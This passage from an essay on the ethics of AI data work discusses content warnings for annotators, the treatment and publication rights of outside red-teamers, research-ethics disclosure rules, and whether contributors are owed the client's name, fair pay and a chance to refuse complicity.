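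These designers began by guessing how much the workers could bear. They had no common standard and relied mainly on intuition. One assumed that regular internet users had already seen this kind of material. Another went through examples with colleagues to agree on a limit, and a third considered whether the share of negative material was high enough to need a warning.

They also disagreed about what counts as a warning:

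| What the designer provides | Example | What the worker still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | "toxicity", "minority groups" | Whether the task contains abuse or only discusses it |
| A general caution | There may be sensitive or controversial material | The subject and how severe it is |
| The type of content | The task involves hate speech or stereotypes | How much there is and how extreme it gets |
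| The possible effects | The task may cause fear and depression | What in the task might cause them |
| A question before the task starts | Continue, or withdraw without penalty | Anything the task description leaves out |

Employers rarely decided what workers should be told about the risks. At one company, a quality department reviewed every task before workers saw it, but a designer elsewhere said that nobody would face consequences for failing to inform workers. Another designer reused a supervisor's template unchanged. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

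Some designers became more careful after hearing from workers. One received a message from a worker who said a task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Another stopped asking for comments, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. On one platform, workers who quit early never saw the feedback form, so designers were least likely to hear from the people their tasks had upset most. One designer facing this problem adapted a survey tool to ask workers why they were leaving.

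Many designers feared that a clear warning would drive workers away or influence their answers. One preferred to tell workers they would be giving their opinions of a computer system, without mentioning the study's sensitive subject. Others thought warnings improved the data, and one designer had noticed that workers gave shorter, vaguer answers when the warning was inadequate.

The worry that a warning will influence answers is reasonable when a researcher wants to measure spontaneous reactions. It is weaker for ordinary labelling, because a worker who has to mark hate speech will read a definition of it in the instructions anyway. A warning could still discourage the people most sensitive to the material from taking part. A designer who needs their judgement could recruit them openly and pay them properly.

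Qian and colleagues had few participants from large commercial labelling operations, so practice at the biggest vendors may be better or worse than the study found. Designers who care about workers may have been more willing to be interviewed, although the recruitment messages avoided mentioning harm or ethics.

### Why a general warning may not amount to consent

The warning "This task may contain sensitive content" gives workers few of the facts they need for informed consent, partly because people understand "sensitive" differently. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held separate design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 platform employees. One designer took "sensitive" to mean private information about workers, while another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix. A worker described an upsetting task that its designer had not presented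 as sensitive.

An executive at one platform suggested giving workers a number, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain type of material. This would be more informative than a warning without a number, but workers need the figure for a whole shift. If each item carries an independent 1 per cent risk, someone who labels 200 items has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of seeing such material at least once, and would see it twice on average.

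Even after a precise warning, people can't know how they will react. One worker realized only by watching a violent fight that they never wanted to see anyone get hurt again. Consent at the start is therefore not enough, and workers also need to be able to stop. Another worker in the same study found part of a task too distressing but felt there was "no option than to complete it". One designer in *Locating Risk* let workers quit without harming their record, but those who quit lost their pay for the task.

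Several workers wanted partial payment if they stopped because of the content, and at least one designer agreed. Workers also asked for higher rates, typically $30 to $50 an hour; one of them had been getting $12.50. Some designers worried that more money would tempt people to ignore their limits. One proposed not advertising the extra pay, which would reduce the temptation but withhold another fact workers need. The platform executive instead suggested letting workers swap a harmful item for five harmless ones at the same pay. This gives workers a real choice only if the platform has enough harmless work, and the harmless option still takes longer.

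Warnings written for people who read harmful material don't fully cover red-teaming, because red-teamers also have to think like someone who wants to cause harm, sometimes for hours. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that a good red-teamer needs an "antagonistic imagination", and found little research on how the work affects people. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure jobs for red-teamers. It also recommends that they practise "de-roling" after a session, or deliberately stepping out of the part they have been playing. A warning for this work should mention the role-playing as well as the material.

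Companies may provide little help afterwards. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One red-teamer said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. In another team, managers gradually moved women onto work with AI-generated pornography after men had complained about its effects or left, although agreeing to join a red team does not mean agreeing to that assignment.

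Secrecy can make the harm worse, as it did for the data worker whose NDA kept her from confiding in her psychotherapist. A vendor could solve this by adding one sentence to the NDA that lets contributors discuss their work with a doctor or therapist, who must keep it confidential anyway.

### What red-teamers learn about the model and their findings

In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o for several months before its release. They used versions from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion. A flaw they found in an early version might be gone by release, so testers can't tell from their own results whether the released model still has it.

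The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could follow its findings further and see whether a fix had worked. In May 2025 it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings and repeated rounds of probing, strengthening and retesting.

Individual testers have less influence. OpenAI pays members of its Red Teaming Network for their time and has them work under an NDA. It says it has published many of their findings in blog posts and in system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results. But it warns applicants that projects may remain confidential "for an indefinite period", though members are free to publish their other research. Members can learn from a system card that OpenAI knew about a type of problem, but unless the card is very detailed, they won't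 know whether it refers to their own finding.

Companies' reports also vary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, that it includes outside testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", and it named several of the testing organisations. Another company said in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it preferred not to name the organisations it used. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that there is no standard for what such reports should contain or how they should evaluate fixes.

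The developer decides whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes and governance but don't replace them. Testers therefore can't expect a vote on the release, but they could reasonably expect an explanation of the decision. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists greater public trust among the benefits of using outside testers. When OpenAI says that more than 100 outsiders tested GPT-4o, it draws on the credibility of all of them, including any whose advice it rejected.

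Some red-teamers learn that their findings are unwelcome. One of those interviewed by Ren and colleagues found a serious weakness in a weather-forecasting system. Managers ordered the team to stop its attacks, and "they were furious". Another red-teamer's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Eleven participants said their organisations brought in red-teamers only after building the software, when a deep flaw is expensive to fix. These interviews can't show how American companies behave, but any company close to a launch has a similar reason to dislike reports of serious flaws.

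Testers may also want to know how a company will reuse their findings. OpenAI says it can turn red-team data into automated tests for future models. Findings can also influence training. Markov and colleagues report that OpenAI's own red-teamers found its content filter overreacted to words such as "black", even in a sentence about cats, and that researchers then created new training examples to correct the error. A company that promised not to train on an outside tester's prompts could still create new examples based on what the tester found.

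### Should testers hear back, publish and have legal protection?

A developer could tell each tester whether it had reproduced the problem, whether it had changed anything, and whether the released model still had the flaw. The British institute's work with OpenAI shows that close feedback is possible with at least one trusted organisation. Giving it to hundreds of individuals would take more staff time, and a list of unfixed problems would be valuable to an attacker. The developer could limit that risk by telling testers only about their own findings, which they may be able to check themselves once the model is public.

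A right to publish after a delay would go further, because a company could no longer keep a finding quiet by never giving permission. In ordinary software security, researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The rules of OpenAI's 2023 programme of rewards for reporting software flaws, as quoted by Fortune (2023), set no such limit and required participants to keep details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release.

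The security objection is stronger for AI models than for most software, because a developer may not know how to remove a dangerous behaviour within 90 days, and the same method may work on other companies' models. The British institute also used non-public access to find failures that outside attackers would have struggled to reproduce, and publishing the details could help those attackers. A tester could still publish the type of problem, the date they reported it and the developer's response, without the method. An independent body could decide whether a particular finding needed a longer delay.

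OpenAI has moved partway towards this for outside organisations. In November 2025 it said it was sharing more about the confidentiality and publication terms in its agreements with them. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised the announcement, OpenAI reviews drafts only to remove proprietary or risky information, and an assessor's pay doesn't depend on the results. These protections are useful, but much depends on what OpenAI considers proprietary. If that includes a model's failure rate, for example, OpenAI could remove the main result of an assessor's report.

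Testers without a contract need a different protection, because probing a model may break its terms of use. A developer could promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they stay within a published scope, avoid harming anyone and promptly report what they find. OpenAI already defines a scope for its Safety Bug Bounty, which covers problems such as an AI agent leaking a user's sensitive information. Whistleblower laws may protect some people who report wrongdoing, but a flaw in a model may not count as wrongdoing.

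The objection to promising testers protection is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher, and even an honest tester can cause harm. In 2026 Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models, set up an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet, but OpenAI reports that a configuration error let the models reach it. A promise of protection could therefore require testers to register beforehand and run risky experiments only in an environment the developer has approved. The promise would bind only the developer that made it, so if a test damaged someone else's computer, the owner could still sue.

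## Do the rules of research ethics protect people who make AI data?

University researchers usually have to tell people a good deal about a study, often including who is paying for it, before asking them to take part. If such rules had covered the FrontierMath mathematicians, Epoch might have had to name OpenAI as the funder from the start or convince an ethics board that it couldn't. But research ethics mainly protects the people whom researchers study, and most contributors are helping to make data about something other than themselves.

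### What research participants must be told

The best-known international standard for medical research is the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), which dates from 1964. Under the current version, researchers must tell each participant about the study's aims, methods, risks, "sources of funding" and "any potential conflicts of interest". They must also disclose the funding and any potential conflicts in their research plan and in the published results. Participants should be able to hear the general results if they wish.

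Canada has a similar policy for institutions that receive money from its three federal research agencies, and it covers all their research with people. Under Article 3.2 of the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, participants should generally learn "the identity of the funder or sponsor", whether anyone might commercialise the findings, and whether the researchers, their institutions or the sponsors have a conflict of interest. Not every item applies to every study, but researchers should explain to the ethics board why they left one out. The University of Guelph tells its researchers to put the sponsor's full name on the consent form, though its board will consider exceptions.

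The main American regulation, known as the Common Rule, leaves more to judgement. Researchers must give people "the information that a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part, as UNC Charlotte's *Requirements Elements of Informed Consent* (2023) summarises. The regulation also lists specific items to disclose, such as the study's purpose and foreseeable risks, but not its funder. Ethics boards might therefore disagree about whether a reasonable person would want to know that an army was paying for a study.

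| What participants should learn | Helsinki (2024) | TCPS 2 (2022) | Common Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paying | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Possible commercial use | Not listed | Yes | Only for biological samples |
| Later uses of the data | Foreseeable reuse of identifiable data | Anticipated uses | Whether researchers may remove names and reuse identifiable data |

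Some studies would fail if participants knew everything in advance. A psychologist who wants to know what makes people return a lost wallet can't announce that she dropped it on purpose. The Canadian policy lets an ethics board approve incomplete disclosure, or even deception, if all of these conditions hold:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- Withholding the information is unlikely to harm the participants' welfare.
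- With full prior consent, it would be impossible or impracticable to answer the research question properly.
- The researchers have defined exactly how they will depart from normal consent.
- Any plan to debrief participants meets the policy's standards.

"Impracticable" means so difficult that it jeopardises the research, not merely inconvenient. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers withheld and why. Researchers must debrief participants whenever possible, practicable and appropriate, preferably while participants can still withdraw their data.

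Commercial secrecy would rarely meet the third condition. Mathematicians could have written equally hard problems knowing that OpenAI was paying, so Epoch could not have argued that the benchmark required keeping this from them. It might have argued that OpenAI would not have paid without secrecy, but that concerns the budget rather than the research design. Debriefing the mathematicians afterward would have been a poor substitute for telling them beforehand, because OpenAI already had the problems by the time Epoch was free to name it.

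The Canadian policy also requires researchers to tell participants during a study about any change that might affect their willingness to continue. This rule would have helped Sama's workers, who, according to the company, learned only after starting that OpenAI's instructions covered illegal images. Participants who withdraw are entitled to the pay they have earned, or to the full amount if the payment was a lump sum. This would help workers on open platforms who lose their pay when they abandon a distressing task.

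### Who counts as a human subject?

The Common Rule protects a "human subject", meaning a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. The definition covers cases where the researcher gets the information by interacting with the person and then uses or analyses it, and cases where the researcher handles private information that identifies the person. Kaushik, Lipton and London argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2023) that the word "about" decides most cases. Researchers get information from everyone who labels data for them, but that information is often about something other than the labeller.

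Suppose a worker marks the nouns and verbs in a thousand sentences, and researchers use her labels to train a model to do the same. On Kaushik and colleagues' account, she is not a human subject. Her labels describe the sentences rather than her. The researchers also need her payment details, which are about her, but they don't analyse those to learn anything general.

A rater can become a research subject without doing anything differently. If engineers use his ratings of insulting comments only to train a filter, they are not studying him, just as they would not be studying a worker who labels nouns. He becomes a subject when researchers investigate why he and other raters disagree and compare their answers by age or politics.

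A mathematician who writes a benchmark problem is also supplying information about something other than herself. The information would be about her if the researchers were studying how mathematicians respond to different incentives. In an experiment Kaushik and colleagues describe, researchers paid one group of workers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage. They offered another group a further 15 cents for each question that fooled a model, then studied how the two groups' questions differed. Those workers were human subjects. Epoch likewise paid Tier 4 authors for problems that o4-mini couldn't solve, but it did this to get hard problems, not to study the authors.

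Kaushik and colleagues defend this distinction by pointing out that researchers sometimes label their own data, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. They argue that the same task should be classified the same way when a hired worker does it, since she is "augmenting the labor capacity of researchers". If supplying useful information were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, which would be absurd.

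The argument is convincing about the category, but the two people may not know the same things. A researcher who labels her own data normally knows who funds the project and what it is for, while a worker who takes over the task may know neither. If contributors are an extension of the research team, that is a reason to tell them what the rest of the team knows.

Kaushik and colleagues want employment law, workplace safety rules and other labour standards to protect contributors. Their research received grants from Amazon, which runs MTurk, and from Meta. Both companies benefit from lighter oversight of this kind of work. They disclose the grants, and readers can judge the argument without assuming they are impartial.

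Ethics boards disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not count. Under Loyola University's guidance, any project counts if it gathers data by interacting with participants, such as through a survey, and then publishes the data. A labeller might therefore be a human subject at one university but not at the other.

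A contributor who does count as a human subject may still not get the full list of disclosures, because the Common Rule exempts many low-risk studies from most of its requirements. Researchers can't grant themselves this exemption and have to ask the ethics board, so at least someone else looks at the plan.

Katie, the former MTurk labeller, was a research subject when she told Ajmani and colleagues about her work, but not when she tagged border crossings for an unknown client. Research ethics therefore gave her a stronger claim to know the purpose of the interview than the purpose of the tagging.

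### How two studies can avoid one review

Kaushik and colleagues identified a loophole that lets research on workers escape ethics review, even though the workers do the same tasks. One team pays workers to write questions, trains a model on the questions and releases the dataset, with a code number in place of each worker's name. This team may not need approval because it has analysed only information from the workers, not about them. Another team downloads the dataset and studies the workers. It may not need approval either, because it has never interacted with them and can't identify them. A single team doing both parts would have needed a review.

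This has already happened, though nothing suggests that anyone planned it to avoid oversight. Three groups published language datasets with anonymous worker codes. Other researchers then used these datasets to show that a model trained on some workers' writing did worse on other workers' writing, and to train models to predict which worker had written a given text.

Removing names reduces the risk that someone will trace an embarrassing answer to its author, but it doesn't change how the team that first collected the data treated the workers. In another project, researchers asked workers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, then sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language. Someone could use such a dataset to study which workers were most inclined to a particular kind of abuse, or best at it.

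The proposed solution is to add the word "releases" to the Common Rule. A person would then be a human subject if a researcher obtains information by interacting with them and "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" it. A team that planned to publish a dataset would need approval before collecting it if others could use the data to study the workers, even if the team removed their names. Later teams could use the anonymous data without a new review if they didn't try to identify anyone.

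Researchers could still avoid review by keeping the data to themselves, because the new word would not apply to unreleased data. A team could collect everything under one plan, analyse only the labels, remove the names and then study the workers under another. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards address this by reviewing a series of related studies together. That would be difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data.

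The amendment would mostly help people who label data for universities. It might also encourage some researchers to delete the worker codes, which would protect workers' privacy but make it harder to tell how much a dataset depends on a few people.

### How often do researchers ask an ethics board?

*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) examined all 6,776 papers accepted from 2015 to 2020 by three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 703 used crowdworkers, people hired through platforms such as MTurk. Only 14, or 2 per cent, mentioned that an ethics board had approved or exempted the work. Some researchers may have consulted a board without reporting it, and many may not have needed to consult one.

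Shmueli and colleagues call crowdworkers' status as human subjects a "gray area" in some cases. They warn that requiring approval for everything could have a "chilling effect" on universities, which would have to compete with companies that face no such rule. This position is milder than treating all crowdwork for machine learning as research on human subjects, though Kaushik and colleagues group them with those who would do so.

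They do think it is harder than it looks to separate tasks that collect information about the worker from tasks that don't. People who write a story from a set of photographs reveal something about themselves, and people who decide whether a post is hateful may too. Even when the task is only to mark nouns, MTurk automatically gives the researcher the time each worker took.

The sharpest disagreement is over worker IDs. MTurk gives each worker a permanent code linked to their Amazon account, and a web search for the code could once turn up product reviews the worker had written. Shmueli and colleagues therefore count the ID as identifiable private information, so a researcher who stores it would need an initial review. The Common Rule's wording supports them, because it covers a researcher who merely "obtains" such information. But under the same reading, a laboratory's staff could become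 human subjects as soon as the laboratory stored their bank details, which is the kind of result that Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd.

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's review board exempted the crowdsourced building of language datasets from its oversight, including experiments on how best to collect the data. The researchers, who had consulted the board, kept their workers' MTurk IDs. Shmueli and colleagues would have wanted a review because of the IDs, and Kaushik and colleagues would have wanted one because experiments that compare ways of organising workers produce information about the workers.

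### What conferences ask about consent

Conferences have some influence over companies as well as universities, because both want to publish there. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* applies to papers submitted to the main NLP conferences. Authors must say whether they reported the instructions and risk warnings they gave annotators, how they recruited and paid the annotators, and whether an ethics board approved or exempted the project. A question about consent includes this example: "did your instructions to crowdworkers explain how the data would be used?"

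Authors may answer no to a question on the Responsible NLP Checklist if they justify it. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, the completed checklist has appeared with each accepted paper, so readers can see the answers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a similar checklist that covers instructions, pay, risks and ethics approval. Its consent question covers people whose "asset", such as a dataset, is used in the research, but does not clearly cover the annotators who labelled it. Under the code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, researchers should follow their institution's review process or, if there isn't one, can use an informal equivalent, such as asking their peers. Researchers at a company without a review process could therefore comply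 by consulting colleagues who also want the project to succeed.

None of these questions covers whether annotators knew who was funding the work. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors to disclose who paid for a project, including its data collection and labelling, but they disclose this to readers, after the paper has been accepted. Epoch met this kind of standard when it thanked OpenAI in the fifth version of its paper, but that acknowledgement came too late for the mathematicians.

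Checklists seem to work best when the question is specific. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, studied 143 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that used crowdworkers. Ten per cent reported an ethics review and 8 per cent reported consent. In 2021, when NeurIPS first asked for the workers' estimated hourly wage, the share of papers that reported payment rose from 12 to 54 per cent. The share that mentioned ethics review rose only from 18 to 19 per cent. Mentions of consent rose from 9 to 17 per cent, but this was an increase from three papers to eight.

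The NLP checklist had a less visible effect. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement after the checklist was introduced in 2022. Reporting had been improving faster before then, perhaps because researchers were already adopting the practices on the checklist. Their measure left out consent and ethics review but covered the release of written instructions, which would be the easiest place to check what annotators were told. Researchers had released these for only 34 per cent of tasks.

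### Why most companies fall outside the rules

The Common Rule binds only institutions that accept US federal funds or agree to follow it. Most American universities apply it to all their research with people, whoever pays. An AI company that takes no federal research money can hire thousands of annotators without consulting an ethics board, although some companies have set up their own committees.

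Even a company bound by the rule could often argue that it was not doing research. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A university that studies how people rate chatbots wants to publish findings that hold beyond its own experiment, while a company may collect the same ratings only to improve its next model. Shmueli and colleagues go further and place all industry research outside the definition. That seems too broad, since companies also publish scientific papers, but it fits most commercial data work.

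Katya's job at Mercor would fail every part of the test. She worked for a private vendor, the client probably wanted a product, and her prompts and rubrics were not about her. FrontierMath is a closer case because Epoch published a scientific paper about the benchmark, but the paper was about mathematics and AI models, so the mathematicians were not its subjects.

A contributor may have other protection, such as data-protection law, which can apply to a company because it holds information about a person, whether or not it is doing research. But the Canadian policy and the Declaration of Helsinki require researchers to tell research participants who funds the study, and that duty covers few of the people who make AI data.

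### Where the norm of naming sponsors came from

Social scientists adopted stricter rules on sponsorship partly because of scandals in which neither collaborators nor the people being studied knew who was funding the research.

In 1964 the US Army began Project Camelot, a plan to spend several million dollars on predicting and influencing political upheaval in developing countries. The following year Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist from the University of Pittsburgh, approached scholars in Chile about taking part and concealed the Army's role. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist working in Santiago, knew of the Army's role from an invitation he had received, and he told his Chilean colleagues. Chilean newspapers and politicians protested, and the Defense Department cancelled the project in July 1965, before the main research had begun.

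Nutini had wanted the Chileans as fellow researchers. Like the FrontierMath mathematicians, they were experts invited to contribute to a project without being told who the client was, but the Chileans found out in time to refuse.

The CIA concealed its money more thoroughly. From 1955 to 1965 it funded research on behaviour, stress and interrogation through a foundation, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, later renamed the Human Ecology Fund. Some of the scientists it funded knew where the money came from, but many did not. Jay Schulman, a sociologist who had used a grant to study Hungarian refugees, later told the journalist John Marks that he blamed his own naivety for not questioning the source. The refugees could not have given informed consent to helping the CIA, because Schulman himself didn't know they were helping it.

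A rule requiring researchers to name their funder would not have been enough here, because Schulman could have truthfully named the foundation and still misled everyone. The same problem arises when a vendor tells contributors its own name but not the client's, or when a client orders data through another company. Participants need to know who is ultimately paying, which requires someone further up the chain to be willing to tell them.

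After Camelot, the American Anthropological Association investigated its members' ties to government. In 1967 it adopted a statement that anthropologists should reveal their sponsors and funding sources when the people they study, or the host country, ask. Its 1998 code required them to be open about their sources of support without being asked. Its 2012 principles kept the duty to be open about sponsors. The Canadian policy addresses the same danger by calling it unethical to carry out "clandestine activities for intelligence, police or military purposes" under the guise of research.

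The 1998 code extended this openness to "persons studied or providing information". That is broader than the Common Rule, because someone can provide information without being its subject. An anthropologist who asks a villager for the names of local plants is learning about plants, but under the code she must still tell him who is paying for the research.

If AI companies followed the same rule, they would have to name the client to labellers, raters and mathematicians. But the code was written for anthropologists, and even among them the association did not rule on complaints. AI companies never agreed to the code, so holding them to the same standard requires a moral argument. Kauffman provided information when she marked tracks in a desert for a client she never identified, but she would have had a claim under the code only if an anthropologist had run the project.

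## Is a paid contributor owed more than the task and the pay?

GeoHIVE could argue that it treated Kauffman fairly because it showed her the images, instructions and price, and she was free to choose a different task. Most trade works this way. People can put their savings into a bad pension after being told much less than a volunteer is told before a drug trial, even though losing the savings may harm their health more than the trial would. *Misleading by omission*, a philosophy paper from Lancaster University, uses this comparison to explain Alan Wertheimer's view that research ethics demands an unusual amount of disclosure. If ordinary consent is enough for pensions, there has to be a reason why contributors are owed more.

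### Facts that would change the decision

One possible reason is that people should be able to make an informed choice:

1. Anyone who asks for a person's agreement should tell them any fact that would make them refuse.
2. For some contributors, the client's name or the purpose of the work is such a fact.
3. So whoever recruits these contributors should tell them the client's name or the purpose.

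The second premise is true of Kauffman, who objected to military clients, and perhaps of some of the FrontierMath mathematicians.

The first premise is harder to defend as a rule for every agreement. Someone may care strongly about the politics of the people they sleep with, but nobody has a duty to announce their politics to a new partner. *Misleading by omission* gives this example and also the philosopher Tom Walker's objection that respecting people's choices means not interfering with them, which doesn't obviously require helping people choose.

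The premise is more convincing when one side can't find out the fact by asking. People can ask a new partner about politics, but contributors often have no way to learn who the client is.

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) supports a narrower version of the premise. John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore, Golde had already arranged to keep parts of it for research. For almost seven years afterwards, Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles so that Golde could take samples of his blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. When Moore asked whether the samples had any commercial value, he was told they had none. During this period, Golde developed a cell line from them, the university patented it, and Golde acquired the rights to 75,000 shares in a company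 that wanted to use it.

The court ruled that a doctor who asks for consent must disclose any personal research or financial interest that may affect his medical judgement. Such an interest is "material" because a reasonable patient would want to know about it before deciding. The court was considering only whether Moore could sue, so it assumed his allegations were true.

The court also said that a doctor can't avoid disclosing a research interest by arguing that the patient might object to the research. The same reasoning applies to a vendor that hides a client's name because contributors might leave, since a name that could make them leave matters to their decision.

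But the doctor's duty came from his patient's trust in his advice. The university, Golde's fellow researcher and two companies had no such duty of their own, though they too stood to gain from Moore's cells. Mercor offered Katya a job and wasn't advising her about her health. *Moore* therefore helps identify which facts are material, but it doesn't show that a vendor has to disclose them.

Justice Mosk, who dissented, doubted that the ruling would help patients much. To win damages, a patient would have to prove that he would have refused if informed, and that no reasonably prudent person would have agreed. Almost anyone with Moore's illness would have had the operation. A pacifist who unknowingly labelled drone footage would fail the same test, because many reasonable people would take the job.

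Courts use this test because harmed patients may sincerely but wrongly believe they would have refused treatment. A vendor deciding what to tell people beforehand doesn't have this problem. It can't know each person's views, but it can expect some objections in a large group. If only one mathematician in twenty would refuse to work for OpenAI, the chance that a group of 60 includes at least one is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and the vendor can tell all 60 in one sentence.

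Contributors may need to know some facts about a project's finances without needing to know all of them. *Misleading by omission* calls the inference from some to all an "informational fallacy": a government should warn people about severe storms, but it doesn't follow that it has to inform them about the weather in general. A mathematician should be told that OpenAI will own her problem, but she hardly needs the names of all Epoch's donors.

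### Taking part in something you object to

A second argument is about complicity:

1. People have a reason not to help with something they consider seriously wrong.
2. They can act on that reason only if they know what they are helping with.
3. The people who recruit them often know this, or could find out.
4. So recruiters should find out and tell them.

Google employees made a similar argument in August 2018, after The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Google had briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees on the project. More than 1,400 signed a letter that said, "To make ethical choices, Googlers need to know what we're building." BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* includes the full letter.

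In the letter, employees asked Google for enough openness to let each person make an ethical choice about what to work on. They also asked for ombudspeople, published assessments of disputed projects such as Dragonfly and Maven, and an ethics review that included ordinary employees. Some employees had not known that Google was using their work for Dragonfly, and one developer called this "a special kind of betrayal". In November, Google employees (2018) asked again to know what they were building and to have "a say in these significant decisions".

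People care about more than whether they are to blame. A vegetarian who unknowingly eats meat has done nothing wrong, but still has a complaint against the cook who hid it in the soup. So even if contributors aren't to blame for what they unknowingly help with, telling them does more than give them something to feel guilty about.

A stronger objection is that one labeller makes almost no difference. If she refuses to mark a few hundred drone images, someone else will mark them. Some people think it is wrong to take part in a harmful project even if it would go ahead without them, and others think only the consequences matter. A vendor doesn't have to settle this, because if it knows that many contributors would refuse on principle, the argument from informed choice already gives it a reason to tell them what the work is for.

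The complicity argument is strongest for uses such as weapons, surveillance and censorship. It also applies to contributors who believe making AI more capable is dangerous. But it gives a copywriter little reason to demand the name of a client that wants better product descriptions.

Knowing about a project doesn't give people the power to refuse it. In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged the company to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). In May, Fortune (2026) reported that staff at Google DeepMind in Britain wanted an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google turned down their request for union recognition but offered talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

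In November, two unions asked a government body to trigger a ballot on union recognition at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites a WIRED report. By then some staff had already left. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over the company's military contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes a failed attempt to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon.

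A contributor paid by the task can refuse a task without giving up a career, if she can afford to lose the income. Information may therefore be more useful to her than to a permanent employee.

### A fair price

Hiding the client may also affect what contributors earn:

1. A price is unfair if one side obtained it by hiding a fact that would have led the other to ask for much more.
2. Some contributors would ask for much more if they knew the client or its plans to resell their work.
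3. So hiding those facts makes their pay unfair.

The first premise conflicts with ordinary business practice. A developer who wants a whole street may buy the houses through several companies to keep the owners from learning of the plan and holding out for a much higher price. Many people would call this shrewd rather than dishonest. Even in *Moore*, the court noted that a doctor is not his patient's financial adviser. He has to disclose his interests because they may affect his medical judgement, not because the patient could have asked for money.

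The argument is stronger when people accept lower pay because they believe in the purpose. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested how purpose affects work by hiring 2,471 people in the United States and India through MTurk to click on the centres of cells in images. They earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents.

The experimenters thanked one group and told its members they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. A second group heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third got the same description and a warning that their labels would be thrown away.

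| What the researchers said | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels will help medical researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | $1.34 |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | $1.41 |
| The labels will be thrown away | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | $1.49 |

People who were told about the medical purpose were more likely to start and considerably more likely to keep going. They were not significantly more accurate than people who were told nothing. The differences in hourly pay fit the idea that people will work for less if they value the result, but they were not statistically significant. More of the people who knew the purpose kept working as the rate fell.

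The first group was also thanked, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from being told the purpose alone. It also didn't test an unwelcome purpose, such as surveillance. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment, and the images were photoshopped, so the purpose that motivated them was apparently false.

The effect on pay may be larger among experts. Chandler and Kapelner cite an earlier study of job offers in which scientists who had recently finished PhDs wanted higher pay to do research for a company, where they would have less intellectual freedom. A mathematician who similarly accepts less pay from a non-profit, and then learns that OpenAI owns her problem, has a better complaint than the homeowner, because she gave up money for a cause, while the homeowner misjudged how much the buyer wanted the house.

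The experiment also suggests why disclosure shouldn't be left to clients. Clients get more work from contributors by announcing an appealing purpose, but they have a reason to keep quiet about an unappealing one.

Disclosure may not be enough to get contributors better pay. Mosk objected that under *Moore*, patients could refuse to let their cells be commercialised but could not make their consent conditional on a share of the profits. Similarly, a contributor who learns that the client is OpenAI can turn down the offer but probably can't negotiate a better one when thousands of others are waiting for the same task.

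### Misleading people by silence

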